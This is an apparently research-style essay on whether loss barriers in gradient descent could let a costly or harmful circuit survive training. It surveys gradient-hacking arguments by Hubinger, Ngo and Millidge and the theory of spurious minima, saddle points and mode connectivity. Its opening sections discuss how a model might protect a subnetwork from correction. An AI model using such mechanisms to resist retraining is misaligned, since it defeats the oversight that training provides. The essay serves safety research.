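If $k$ stays fixed at 10, $x$ settles at $1/k=0.1$, and a plot of the loss against $x$ alone would show a minimum there. But the slope along $k$ at that point is $x^2/2=0.005$, so gradient descent reduces $k$ too, and $x$ moves outward as the penalty weakens. The ridge therefore exists only when $k$ is held fixed. At a learning rate of 0.01, $k$ takes about 58,000 steps to fall from 10 to 5 and only about 8,000 more to approach zero.

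Ngo is less sure that this pressure would overcome a capable agent's resistance. Many slightly altered versions of the agent might also favour resisting the change, which he thinks could make it hard for gradient descent to find an alteration that ends the resistance. He quotes Hubinger's objection that the models Hubinger worries about would have almost perfect loss. In that case, the loss would not push against their objective, and a gradual penalty would only have to counter random drift and the built-in biases of training. Ngo replies that perfect loss seems irrelevant to systems that act in the real world, because the world is far too complex for them to achieve it.

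Which of them is right about that hardly matters for the question of barriers. If a network has the lowest possible loss, the gap $G$ is zero and the circuit isn't globally costly. Hubinger's defence would then protect a circuit from drift when removing it wouldn't lower the loss.

### Millidge's reply and a true local minimum

Beren Millidge, who wrote the Conjecture post on gradient hacking, argues more generally against such defences. Gradient descent adjusts every part of a harmful subnetwork at once and responds only to the slope at the current point. It also keeps no record of earlier steps, so a subnetwork cannot make up for raising the loss now by lowering it later. Millidge writes that gradient descent would "blithely trigger the tripwire" and then remove the resulting damage.

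He contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which accept any change that lowers the total loss, so one part of a network can get worse as long as another part improves by more. Gradient descent does not allow this, because it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

The reply works against a penalty that lies off the path, because a cliff that the current slope doesn't reflect has no influence on the next step. But at a true local minimum every slope is zero, so gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights simultaneously, leaves them all unchanged. In the earlier one-weight curve with minima near $a=0.974$ and $a=-1.024$, knowing the exact slope at the first minimum doesn't help in reaching the second.

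Because gradient descent is local, its updates don't account for a sharp rise in loss further ahead or for a lower loss on the other side of a barrier. Millidge's statement that everything that can be optimised will be is therefore true only of changes that start to help immediately. He gives a good reason to doubt that a subnetwork could protect itself by making the loss rise sharply if it were changed, but his argument doesn't challenge the existence and adaptation premises.

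While a network is still moving toward a minimum, gradient descent weakens a circuit if weakening it slightly would lower the loss. A costly circuit that ends up protected by a barrier was therefore probably useful for much of the time it was growing. For example, it might have been the best available solution early in training, with later parts of the network coming to depend on it. A circuit that was harmful from the start would have to survive this weakening until the network reached the minimum.

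A reader's comment under *Gradient hacking* describes a small attempt to build in a persistent fault. The commenter trained a network to read handwritten digits but always mistake one digit for another, and also to have zero slope on images of those two digits. The commenter hoped the error would survive further training on the correct labels, but the training removed it. The commenter hadn't tried very hard, however, and remembered the details only roughly. Having zero slope is a much weaker condition than being at a minimum, because the flat point may be a saddle, where even a slight displacement gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

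### Metal grains, memory arrays and blended algorithms

A clearer argument for barriers came from a discussion of grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. To explain grokking, Pope (2022) proposed in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent favours general circuits because more of the training examples reinforce them. If two attention heads each memorise one answer, only one example supports each head. A single head that produces both answers gets support from both examples, so it recovers better from damage caused by training on other examples. In his account, general circuits gradually absorb the ones that memorise single answers.

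A commenter on the post objected that removing a shallow circuit would make the network less accurate. The commenter compared this to a block of metal made of many small crystals, or grains. A single large crystal would have less energy, but most blocks never become one, even over geological time, because atoms need a certain amount of energy, called the activation energy, to leave their places. Grain growth slows exponentially as the activation energy increases. If it is 10 times the typical thermal energy, an atom succeeds on roughly one attempt in 22,000. At 20 times, it succeeds on about one in 485 million.

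Another commenter replied that a network with many weights will almost always have some direction that weakens the shallow circuit and strengthens the general one while barely raising the loss. The objector answered with two examples from computer hardware. One kind of multiplier adds up shifted copies of a number, and another uses Karatsuba's method, which splits numbers into parts to save multiplications. It is hard to see how to turn the first into the second step by step without passing through designs that work worse. Similarly, a one-mebibyte memory array has millions of connections, and changing any single one makes it worse. Adding a row and removing a column might improve the array, but that requires many changes at once.

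The memory array is good evidence that having millions of parameters doesn't by itself prevent a trap. It is less good as a model of a neural network, because its wires are either connected or not, whereas weights can take any value in between and many can change slightly in the same step. The analogy with metal grains has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the disputed barrier exists.

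The second commenter then offered a construction in which there is no barrier. Let a large network contain both algorithms, $A$ and $B$, and let its output be a blend:

$$f_a(x)=a\,A(x)+(1-a)\,B(x)$$

Moving $a$ from 1 to 0 replaces one algorithm with the other. A short calculation shows why this works. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the network's raw output, which means that the penalty for a blend of two outputs is never more than the same blend of their penalties. Averaging over the training examples gives

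$$L(a)\le a\,L_A+(1-a)\,L_B$$

If $B$ has the lower loss, the right-hand side falls steadily as $a$ falls, so the loss never rises above $L_A$. With Gao's values of 0.1 for the dangerous network and 0.0 for the good one, the loss at $a=1/2$ is at most 0.05. Convexity also implies that the slope at $a=1$ is at least $L_A-L_B$, so shifting weight from $A$ to $B$ lowers the loss immediately. A network that contains both algorithms and has $a=1$ is therefore not at a local minimum.

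In an ordinary network, the weights of the final layer play the role of $a$, since they can shrink the contribution of one group of units while increasing that of another. This works only if the two algorithms stay separate all the way to the output. If their results pass through further nonlinear layers, the inequality no longer follows, because those layers may work well on either result alone but badly on a mixture of the two.

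The objector pointed out that this is pruning, because it moves from $A+B$ to $B$ rather than from $A$ to $B$. The other commenter agreed that two complete multiplication algorithms seemed unlikely to develop spontaneously. The interesting case is therefore one where $B$ doesn't exist yet.

Suppose the network has enough idle units to hold $B$, and their outgoing weights are zero. One can set their incoming weights to whatever $B$ requires without changing the output, and then blend from $A$ to $B$. The loss never rises above $L_A$ along this path, so the best-path barrier is zero. But the incoming weights of idle units receive no gradient, so training doesn't push them towards $B$. A costly circuit could therefore survive in such a network because no gradient leads to the alternative, even though there is no barrier.

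If there are no idle units, the algorithms must share weights, and a real barrier can appear. The two-weight chain from earlier solves its task with weights $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Blending the outputs of these two networks gives the right answer at every proportion, but blending their weights leads through the saddle point at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 1. Any curved path also reaches a loss of at least 1, because each weight must change sign, and the output is zero when the first weight reaches zero. This barrier separates two equally good solutions, so neither is a spurious minimum.

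Grokking is weak evidence either way. The networks replaced memorised answers with a general rule while keeping near-perfect accuracy on the training examples, which suggests that any loss barrier between the two was low. However, in one replication that Pope examined, the loss on new examples began to fall at about step 13,000, while the lowest training losses stayed level or rose until about step 23,000. The loss fluctuated throughout, so this doesn't establish that the network climbed a barrier, but near-perfect accuracy is compatible with small rises in loss.

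### Counting dimensions

The claim that a large network will almost always have a way down comes from the physics of random landscapes. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated the average number of critical points (places where the slope is zero) in a random landscape with $N$ dimensions. They sorted the points by height and by index, the fraction of directions in which the landscape curves down, which is 0 at a minimum.

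For a box of side $\ell$, their results reduce, to leading order, to

$$\text{minima}\approx\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_c}\right)^N,\qquad \text{all critical points}\approx\left(\frac{e\,\ell}{\ell_c}\right)^N$$

where $\ell_c$ is a length that depends on how rough the landscape is. The share of critical points that are minima is therefore about $e^{-N}$. With a million dimensions, that is one in $10^{434{,}294}$. But if the box is twice as wide as $\ell_c$, it contains on average about $2^N$ minima, which is also an astronomical number. Minima can be vanishingly rare as a share of critical points and still be everywhere. The existence premise requires only that there are some.

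Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They attributed slow training to the flat regions around saddle points, which can look like local minima. To test the theory, they trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images and searched for critical points with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Points with a higher loss had a higher index, as the theory predicts.

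In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) derived a similar picture from a spin-glass model. In this model, the lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in this band, and argued that finding the global minimum is harder in larger networks but doesn't matter in practice.

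A slightly costly circuit could still sit at a minimum inside the band. Bray and Dean found that nearly all critical points below a certain height are minima. The theory therefore predicts mostly minima near the bottom of the landscape, where a well-trained network would be. The saddles it predicts are higher up, where training is unlikely to stop.

The experimental support is also shakier than it first appeared. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that methods like the one Dauphin and colleagues used can stop where the slope isn't zero. One of their examples varies with $x$ as

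$$\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$$

Its only critical point is at $x=-3$, but the search can settle at $x=\sqrt2$, where the curvature is zero and the slope is still about 3.3. In a nonlinear network, Frye and colleagues found that their searches often ran into such regions, and that the points they collected showed much the same relation between loss and index as the earlier studies reported. The earlier studies may therefore not have measured critical points. Frye and colleagues also cite theoretical work indicating that bad local minima exist for neural networks in almost all cases.

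Even a correct count of critical points would not measure where training is likely to arrive, because it weights them all equally and training is more likely to reach some than others. Bray and Dean suspected a similar bias in simulations of glass, in which researchers first let the material settle and then look for critical points nearby. Their own calculation instead weights all critical points equally, using what they call a "purely flat measure". For gradient descent the bias is extreme. Lee and colleagues proved that it almost never converges to a saddle point with downward curvature, and this holds even if such saddles far outnumber minima.

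The commenter who raised the memory array also objected to the counting argument on the grounds that the weights may start out independent, but training adjusts them to work together. The crude estimate of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ for a million directions depends on the directions being independent. If they instead fall into 20 groups whose members always curve the same way, the chance that all curve up is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

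The spin-glass model makes a similar assumption about inputs. Choromanska and colleagues treat the network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output and give each path its own independent random input. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million such paths but only 100 inputs and 20,100 weights. They acknowledged that their assumptions might be unrealistic, though their simulations behaved like the model. In *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015), they asked whether some of the assumptions could be dropped. The curvatures of trained networks depart from the simplest random-matrix predictions. Huang and Deng report that the bulk of the distribution has heavier tails.

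However, dependence between weights doesn't show that bad minima are common. The way weights depend on each other matters more than the number of weights. In a deep linear network, the weights depend strongly on each other because each one affects the output only through its product with others, yet these networks have no spurious minima under squared error.

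## Small networks in which a wrong unit is held in place

The existence premise is hard to check in most networks because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Researchers avoid this problem by training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network, the teacher. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero and any local minimum with a higher loss is spurious.

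### Copying a teacher of known width

In the most studied version, both networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs and simply add up the units' outputs. If the teacher's units have weight vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ and the student's have $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the loss is

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,v_j\cdot x)\Big)^2\right]$$

The inputs $x$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the average is over all possible inputs, not a finite training set. The teacher's weight vectors usually have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

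Several groups had hoped to prove that this loss has no spurious minima. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it does, for students and teachers of equal width with 6 to 20 units. They had no formula for the minima, so they ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with a loss well above zero, and then proved that a true minimum lies very close by. Suppose the slope at that point is at most $\epsilon$, the curvature in every direction is at least $\lambda$, and $B$ bounds the third derivative. At a distance $t$ in any direction, the loss changes by at least

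$$-\epsilon t+\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2-\frac{B}{6}t^3$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive at some distance $r$. The point then lies inside a closed shell of higher loss, so there must be a local minimum inside the shell. For six units, $\lambda$ is about 0.0047, $r$ is about one ten-millionth, and the loss is at least 0.02508. Safran and Shamir checked the bounds by computer with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

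Every continuous path from the minimum to a better network has to cross the shell, so the best-path barrier is positive. Experiments on large networks cannot establish this.

Ordinary training often ends at such minima. From 1,000 random starts at each width, gradient descent reached a spurious minimum in 0.3% of runs with 6 units, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. Safran and Shamir found none below 6 units. The teacher's weight vectors need not be exactly at right angles. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly so, and the result therefore extends to nearly all randomly chosen teachers of these widths if there are enough inputs.

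### How the other units hold the wrong one in place

Huang and colleagues explained what these minima have in common. They tracked how far each student unit points along each teacher unit and each other student unit, rather than following every weight. With Gaussian inputs, these overlaps determine the loss and its slopes exactly. At the spurious minima, some student units point against the teacher unit they should be copying, and the number that do determines which of several distinct levels the final loss reaches.

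The smallest case that Safran and Shamir published, with six units, illustrates the mechanism. The teacher's first unit computes $\max(0,x_1)$, the second $\max(0,x_2)$, and so on. At the spurious minimum, one student unit has a weight of $-0.60$ on $x_1$ instead of $+1$, and a weight of 0.22 on each of the other inputs. The other five units copy the rest of the teacher almost correctly, each with a weight of 0.99 on its own input, but each also has a weight of 0.31 on $x_1$ instead of 0.

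These extra weights make up for what a reversed unit leaves out. For any number $z$,

$$\max(0,-z)=\max(0,z)-z$$

A unit pointing exactly the wrong way therefore gives the right output minus $z$. If the student copied the teacher except for one such unit, it would be wrong by $x_1$ on every input, and its loss would be 0.5. The other units can reduce this error by together supplying the missing $x_1$. In the trained network, the weights on $x_1$ add up to $-0.60+5\times0.31$, or about 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1.

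The repair is imperfect because each of the five units contributes on only about half of all inputs, so their sum is roughly right on average but wrong on most individual inputs. The remaining loss of 0.025 means the student fails to reproduce about 2.5% of the variance in the teacher's output.

If the reversed unit turns slightly towards its correct direction, the total overshoots and the loss rises, because the other units already supply the missing $x_1$. Reducing their contributions at the same time also raises the loss at first, because the curvature is positive in every direction. Gradient descent therefore pushes the unit back. According to Huang and colleagues, the compensation has to grow with the number of reversed units, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

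Huang and colleagues also tested an optimiser that keeps the student's weight vectors at the same length and at right angles to one another. The units then can't compensate, so these minima cannot exist, which supports the explanation. But the optimiser did not help the student. With 17 units, none of the runs learned the teacher, and their losses ended between 0.18 and 0.30. They suggest that units need to overlap for part of training to find the teacher's directions.

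### How closely this matches a protected costly circuit

The reversed unit passes the tests for a locally useful but globally costly circuit. Because the loss is quadratic in a unit's strength, the published weights are enough to calculate what happens if the reversed unit shrinks to a fraction $s$ of its strength and nothing else changes:

$$L(s)\approx0.025+0.153\,(1-s)^2$$

Weakening the reversed unit always raises the loss, and ablating it raises the loss sevenfold, to 0.179. Yet a network of the same size without a reversed unit reaches zero loss.

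The published weights also give an upper bound on the barrier. In one exact copy of the teacher, the reversed unit has turned around and the other five units keep their roles. The loss on the straight line from the spurious minimum to that copy peaks at about 0.088, which is about 0.063 above the loss at the minimum. The barrier along the best path is therefore positive but no higher than about 0.063.

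All four premises of the barrier argument therefore hold at once in these networks. A minimum with a reversed unit exists, the other units have adapted to that unit, gradient descent with small steps doesn't escape the minimum, and ordinary random starts lead to it. This is the clearest proof available that a loss barrier can keep a costly component in a trained network.

The reversed ReLU itself is less like the circuits that worry safety researchers. It still bends at the right place, $x_1=0$, and the five other units couldn't easily produce that bend without it. It performs a necessary part of the task imperfectly and has no separate function. These experiments don't show a barrier protecting a mechanism that contributes nothing to the task or that interferes with it on rare inputs, as in Gao's example of a model that is dangerous 1% of the time.

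The minima don't depend on several of the simplifications. Networks with 196, 392 or 784 inputs have the same loss levels as the idealised calculation, only more spread out. Also training the output weights makes almost no difference when student and teacher have equal width. With 17 units, 13.24% of runs found the global minimum when the output weights were trained, and 13.25% when they weren't. Stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples follows the same path as gradient descent if the learning rate is small enough. The activation function matters more. Huang and colleagues saw reversed units with leaky ReLUs, which let a small fraction of negative inputs through, but none in the few runs they tried with smooth S-shaped activations.

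### What one or two extra units change

So far the student has had exactly as many units as the teacher. Huang and colleagues trained students of 17, 18 and 19 units to copy a 17-unit teacher, with 10,000 random starts for each width, and sorted the results by the number of reversed units.

| Reversed units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
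| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit removes the minima with a single reversed unit, but not those with two or more. The columns don't add up to 100%, presumably because some runs ended with more than four reversed units and others had not settled. In a separate count for 18 units, 5.62% of runs had not settled and 57.50% had reached the global minimum.

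The paper gives two success rates for 19 units, 99.63% in the breakdown above and 77.50% for plain gradient descent in a table comparing optimisers, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure is more plausible, because training both layers succeeded in 99.48% of runs, and Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with two extra units, for students of up to 20 units. A rate of 77.50% would still be a large improvement on 13%, but it would leave more than a fifth of the runs short of the global minimum.

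A single extra unit helps less as networks grow. Huang and colleagues found that 0.07% of runs got stuck when a nine-unit network was trained to copy an eight-unit one, but 51.46% did when a 20-unit network was trained to copy a 19-unit one.

#### Splitting a unit in two

An extra unit can let a student escape a spurious minimum because one unit can then be split into two that can move separately. If the unit $w_i$ is replaced with $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the two new units always switch on together and their outputs add up to the old output, so the split doesn't change the function or the loss.

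Let the first move by a small amount $\varepsilon u$ and the second by $-\varepsilon u$. To see what happens to the loss, write its curvature with respect to the original unit as

$$H_i=\tfrac12 I+H_i'$$

The term $\tfrac12I$ comes from the unit's interaction with itself and always curves upwards. $H_i'$ comes from its interactions with the teacher and the other student units, and can curve either way. When the two halves move in opposite directions, their sum doesn't change and the term $\tfrac12I$ cancels. To second order, the loss changes by

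$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;u^\top H_i'\,u$$

If $H_i'$ curves downwards in some direction $u$, the old minimum has become a saddle point. Before the split, the upward term outweighed that downward curvature.

In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved that every spurious minimum has at least one unit that would turn the minimum into a saddle point if it were split, provided that the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than the number of teacher units. They couldn't prove that the lengths always satisfy this condition, but in the six-unit example they add up to 5.98, and the limit is 6. The condition also held at every minimum they found in 500 runs at each width from 6 to 100, and splitting any of the units at those minima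 would have produced a saddle point.

Huang and colleagues started at a spurious minimum, added a little random noise to the weights and continued gradient descent. A student with the same width as the teacher stayed at the minimum, while a student with an additional inactive unit escaped.

#### Minima that form only in the wider network

If one extra unit turns the old minima into saddle points, something else must be trapping the 18-unit students. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir noted that their theorem covers only points made by splitting a unit in a narrower network. A wider network can also have minima that don't arise this way.

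Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found such minima by classifying them by symmetry. In the most symmetric family, all the units play equivalent roles, and adding one extra unit turns every minimum into a saddle point with slight downward curvature, about $-0.0075$ for wide networks. In a less symmetric family, one unit plays a different role from the rest, as in the six-unit example. For teachers of eight or more units, this family still exists after one extra unit is added, but adding a second removes it.

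An example from Safran and Shamir shows that a minimum can survive the first extra unit. A nine-unit student is copying an eight-unit teacher, and two of its units point against the same teacher unit, with weights of $-0.19$ and $-0.49$ on the corresponding input. The other seven each add 0.23, so the total is again about 0.94. The two reversed units point in different directions, so this isn't just a minimum of a narrower network with one unit split in two.

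Huang and colleagues found that minima with one reversed unit vanish at 18 units, which seems to contradict Arjevani and Field. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted differently, since a minimum like this one has one odd teacher direction but two reversed student units.

### A trap that survives at every width

Extra units do not always remove the spurious minima, however many are added. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved this by finding a teacher with three units and two inputs for which students of every width from three upwards have spurious minima. Generative AI did much of the mathematical discovery and proof search, and the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

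The weight vector of a unit with two inputs is an arrow in a plane, and its length is the unit's strength. The teacher's arrows all have length 1. At the spurious minimum of the three-unit student, each student arrow points almost directly away from a different teacher arrow.

| Teacher unit | Exactly opposite direction | Student unit | Strength of student unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190° | 1.39 |
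| 150° | 330° | 320° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65° | 0.60 |

The same compensation occurs here, with every unit reversed. The teacher's arrows sum to $(-0.37,-0.37)$. Exact reversals of them would sum to $(0.37,0.37)$, but the student's arrows differ slightly from these in angle and strength, so they sum to $(-0.35,-0.34)$. The remaining loss is about 0.004, or less than 2% of the variance in the teacher's output.

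The trap persists in wider students because splitting has the opposite effect here. If two halves of the 65° unit move apart, the loss curves upwards, so the split network is still at a local minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this by showing that, for any nearby arrangement of the pieces, merging them at their average angle never raises the loss. The network therefore stays at a local minimum even if the 65° unit splits into as many pieces as the student's width allows.

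The results are compatible because the teachers in the earlier splitting results had weight vectors at right angles to each other, and this teacher's three weight vectors are not. Zimmermann and colleagues also explain why extra units can add so little variety. With two inputs and positive output weights, a student at any point of zero slope has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. At such a point, the units of this teacher's student point in at most six directions, however wide the student is.

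#### A local minimum without a barrier

With three units, the minimum is strict, meaning that every nearby setting has a higher loss, so there is a positive barrier around it. The trap is weaker with more than three units, because strength can pass from one piece of the split unit to another without changing the loss, which gives the minimum a flat floor.

In a student with six or more units, the flat floor leads to an exit. First, move all the strength of the split unit into one of its pieces, which leaves at least three idle units. Those can take on the teacher's three directions and then replace the old units, as in the earlier argument about blending two algorithms. If $a$ is the proportion of the replacement completed, the error on every input shrinks by the factor $1-a$, and the loss is

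$$L(a)=(1-a)^2L(0)$$

The best-path barrier is therefore zero for students of six or more units, even though they start at a genuine local minimum.

The reversed units could still stay in place, because the gradient is zero on the flat floor. The theorem also doesn't establish how often training from a random start would reach it.

### Why a learned skip connection removes the trap

The trap disappears if the network has a route from input to output that bypasses the hidden units. Zimmermann and colleagues add a linear skip connection, $b\cdot x$, to the network's output and train its weights $b$ along with the others.

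Their proof starts by dividing a ReLU into two parts:

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$$

The part with the absolute value is the same for a unit and its reversal, so only the linear part can tell them apart. With Gaussian inputs the two parts make separate contributions to the loss. For a network without a skip connection and with output weights of 1,

$$L=L_{\text{abs}}+\frac18\Big\|\sum_iw_i-\sum_jv_j\Big\|^2$$

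where $L_{\text{abs}}$ is the loss if every unit computed $\tfrac12|z|$ instead of a ReLU.

The six-unit example shows the trade-off between the two terms. With one exactly reversed unit, $L_{\text{abs}}$ is zero and the second term is 0.5. When training reaches the minimum, the units have moved away from their ideal directions so that the sum of the weights is nearly right. This reduces the second term to about 0.0005 but raises $L_{\text{abs}}$ to almost 0.025.

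A learned skip connection can supply the missing linear part by itself. The second term becomes half the squared distance between $b$ and its best value, and training can bring this to zero without moving any hidden unit. The hidden units then only have to reduce $L_{\text{abs}}$, for which a reversed unit is as good as a correct one. If $b=v_1$, a student with its first unit exactly reversed copies the teacher perfectly, so the reversal adds no loss and the unit can stay as it is.

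This alone doesn't exclude other spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that there are none under the following conditions:

- The teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane, although there may be more than two inputs.
- The teacher's output weights are positive, and the student's are not negative at the minimum in question.
- The student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher.
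- The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the average squared error over all of them.
- There is one hidden layer of ReLUs, without the constant offsets that networks usually add.

To prove this, they treat each unit as a line through the centre of the plane, since a unit and its reversal now count as the same. They show that at a spurious minimum the student's and teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle. A student with more units than the teacher has too many lines to alternate, so it can't have such a minimum. When the student and teacher have the same number of units, the lines can alternate, but Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

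They expect the result to hold even when the weight vectors don't lie in one plane, but their proof depends on the order of lines around a circle, and they don't know how to extend it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the teachers in the 6- to 20-unit experiments. For finite training sets, it rules out only spurious minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance, and only if the data represent the Gaussian distribution closely enough. Even when there are no spurious minima, gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

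### Deep networks with residual connections

Language models, like most large networks, have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. These connections don't by themselves provide the cure in the theorem. Both kinds of connection let a signal bypass the nonlinear units, but the one in the theorem has weights that can learn whatever linear term is missing, while a standard residual connection passes its input on unchanged. If a reversed unit writes the error $-z$ into one direction of the block's output, cancelling it takes a linear map from the inputs that make up $z$ to that direction. The unchanged copy doesn't provide that map, so some other part of the network would have to learn it.

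Zimmermann and colleagues say that the effect of a learned skip connection in deep networks is still an open question. Their calculations rely on an exact formula for how the outputs of two ReLUs overlap on Gaussian inputs, and there is no equivalent formula for deeper networks. They point to earlier theorems that compare the local minima of other residual architectures with the best linear predictor. That comparison is far too weak to rule out a circuit that slightly raises the loss, since a language model could contain many such circuits and still do much better than any linear predictor.

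The cause of the trap may carry over to language models better than the cure does. Reversing a unit changes its output by exactly $z$ not only for ReLU but also for GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives that are common in language models. A reversed unit would therefore leave the same linear error that other units would have to correct. However, many recent models multiply such a function by a second linear signal. Reversing the function's input then leaves an error that is a product of two signals, which a linear connection can't cancel.

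The benefit of extra width is also hard to transfer to language models. Huang and colleagues call a student overparameterised if it has more units than its teacher, whereas practitioners usually compare the number of weights with the amount of training data. A language model has no known teacher. Larger models keep reaching lower losses on the same kind of text, so any particular model is probably too small to match the process that produced the text, which makes it more like a student narrower than its teacher. Splitting a unit can still give such a student a way out of a minimum, but the high success rates with one or two spare units come from students that already had enough units to copy the teacher exactly.

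## Curved low-loss paths between trained networks

The adaptation premise is that every route to a better network without the circuit first raises the loss. This fails for any pair of networks with a low-loss path between them. Researchers have had good methods for finding such paths since 2018, but the best-known experiments connect pairs of ordinary trained networks that nobody had selected for containing a harmful circuit.

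### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, train two networks from different random starting weights and then hold both fixed, at $w_1$ and $w_2$. They join them with a curve that has one adjustable point $\theta$, which is itself a full set of weights:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

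If $\theta$ lies halfway between the two networks, the path is a straight line. Training moves $\theta$ off that line. Each step picks a random $t$, builds the network $\phi(t)$, measures its loss on a batch of examples and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Another version uses two straight segments that meet at $\theta$. A pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

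The procedure minimises the average loss along the curve rather than the maximum loss, so the upper bounds it gives on the best-path barrier may be loose.

Draxler and colleagues instead use a chain of networks, a method borrowed from chemistry. They space the networks evenly along the straight line between the two endpoints and let each one move downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain. If the networks could also move along the chain, they would slide towards the ends and leave the high-loss stretch in the middle unexamined. The method spaces the networks evenly again after every step, and occasionally adds new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours is well above what would be expected from their own losses. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once.

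### How low the paths run

Both teams mainly used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The training losses in the table come from Garipov and colleagues and include a small penalty on the size of the weights. VGG-16 is a plain 16-layer convolutional network, and the ResNets are much deeper and have residual connections.

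| Network and dataset | Trained networks | Highest on straight line | Highest on curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

At the worst point of the straight line, the VGG-16 network misclassifies 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is no better than guessing. On the curve it never misclassifies more than about 7%, the same as the trained networks.

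Garipov and colleagues also tried a small recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity on test data, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, was 78.9 at the endpoints and rose to a maximum of 615.7 on the straight line and 84.0 on the curve. The loss therefore rises by about 2.05 along the straight line and about 0.06 along the curve.

One of these curves shows that training can stop at a network even when a path leads from it to lower loss with no measurable barrier. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues checked the loss at 121 points along the curve. It was at most 0.141 at these points and fell as low as 0.095. Some of the drop may come from the penalty on weight size. The experiment did not track individual circuits, so we cannot tell whether any disappeared along the curve.

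Draxler and colleagues connected ten trained networks for each architecture. On average, the loss rose more along their paths. The table below includes DenseNets, which are deep networks in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Network and dataset | Trained networks | Highest on path | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.016 |
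| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 0.095 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 0.255 |
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-100 | 1.6167 | 1.9029 | 0.286 |

The paper's title says "essentially no barriers", which is fair if the barriers are compared with the loss of an untrained network, about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. But barriers that are small by that standard could still be high enough to protect a costly circuit. The barrier in the one-weight curve with Gao's two minima is only about 0.05, and a rise of 0.255 could easily include one that high. The true barrier for ResNet-56 may well be much lower, since Draxler and colleagues expected a better-tuned search to find lower paths.

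Garipov and colleagues report that an earlier method, by Freeman and Bruna, struggled to keep test accuracy at even 80% along paths between networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two papers used different architectures, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but it would have been a mistake to take the earlier failures as proof of a barrier. Very small networks, however, seem to have substantial barriers. Draxler and colleagues cite a study that used the chain method on a network with three hidden units and found high barriers, which disappeared when the network had more units.

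#### Paths that change only the scale

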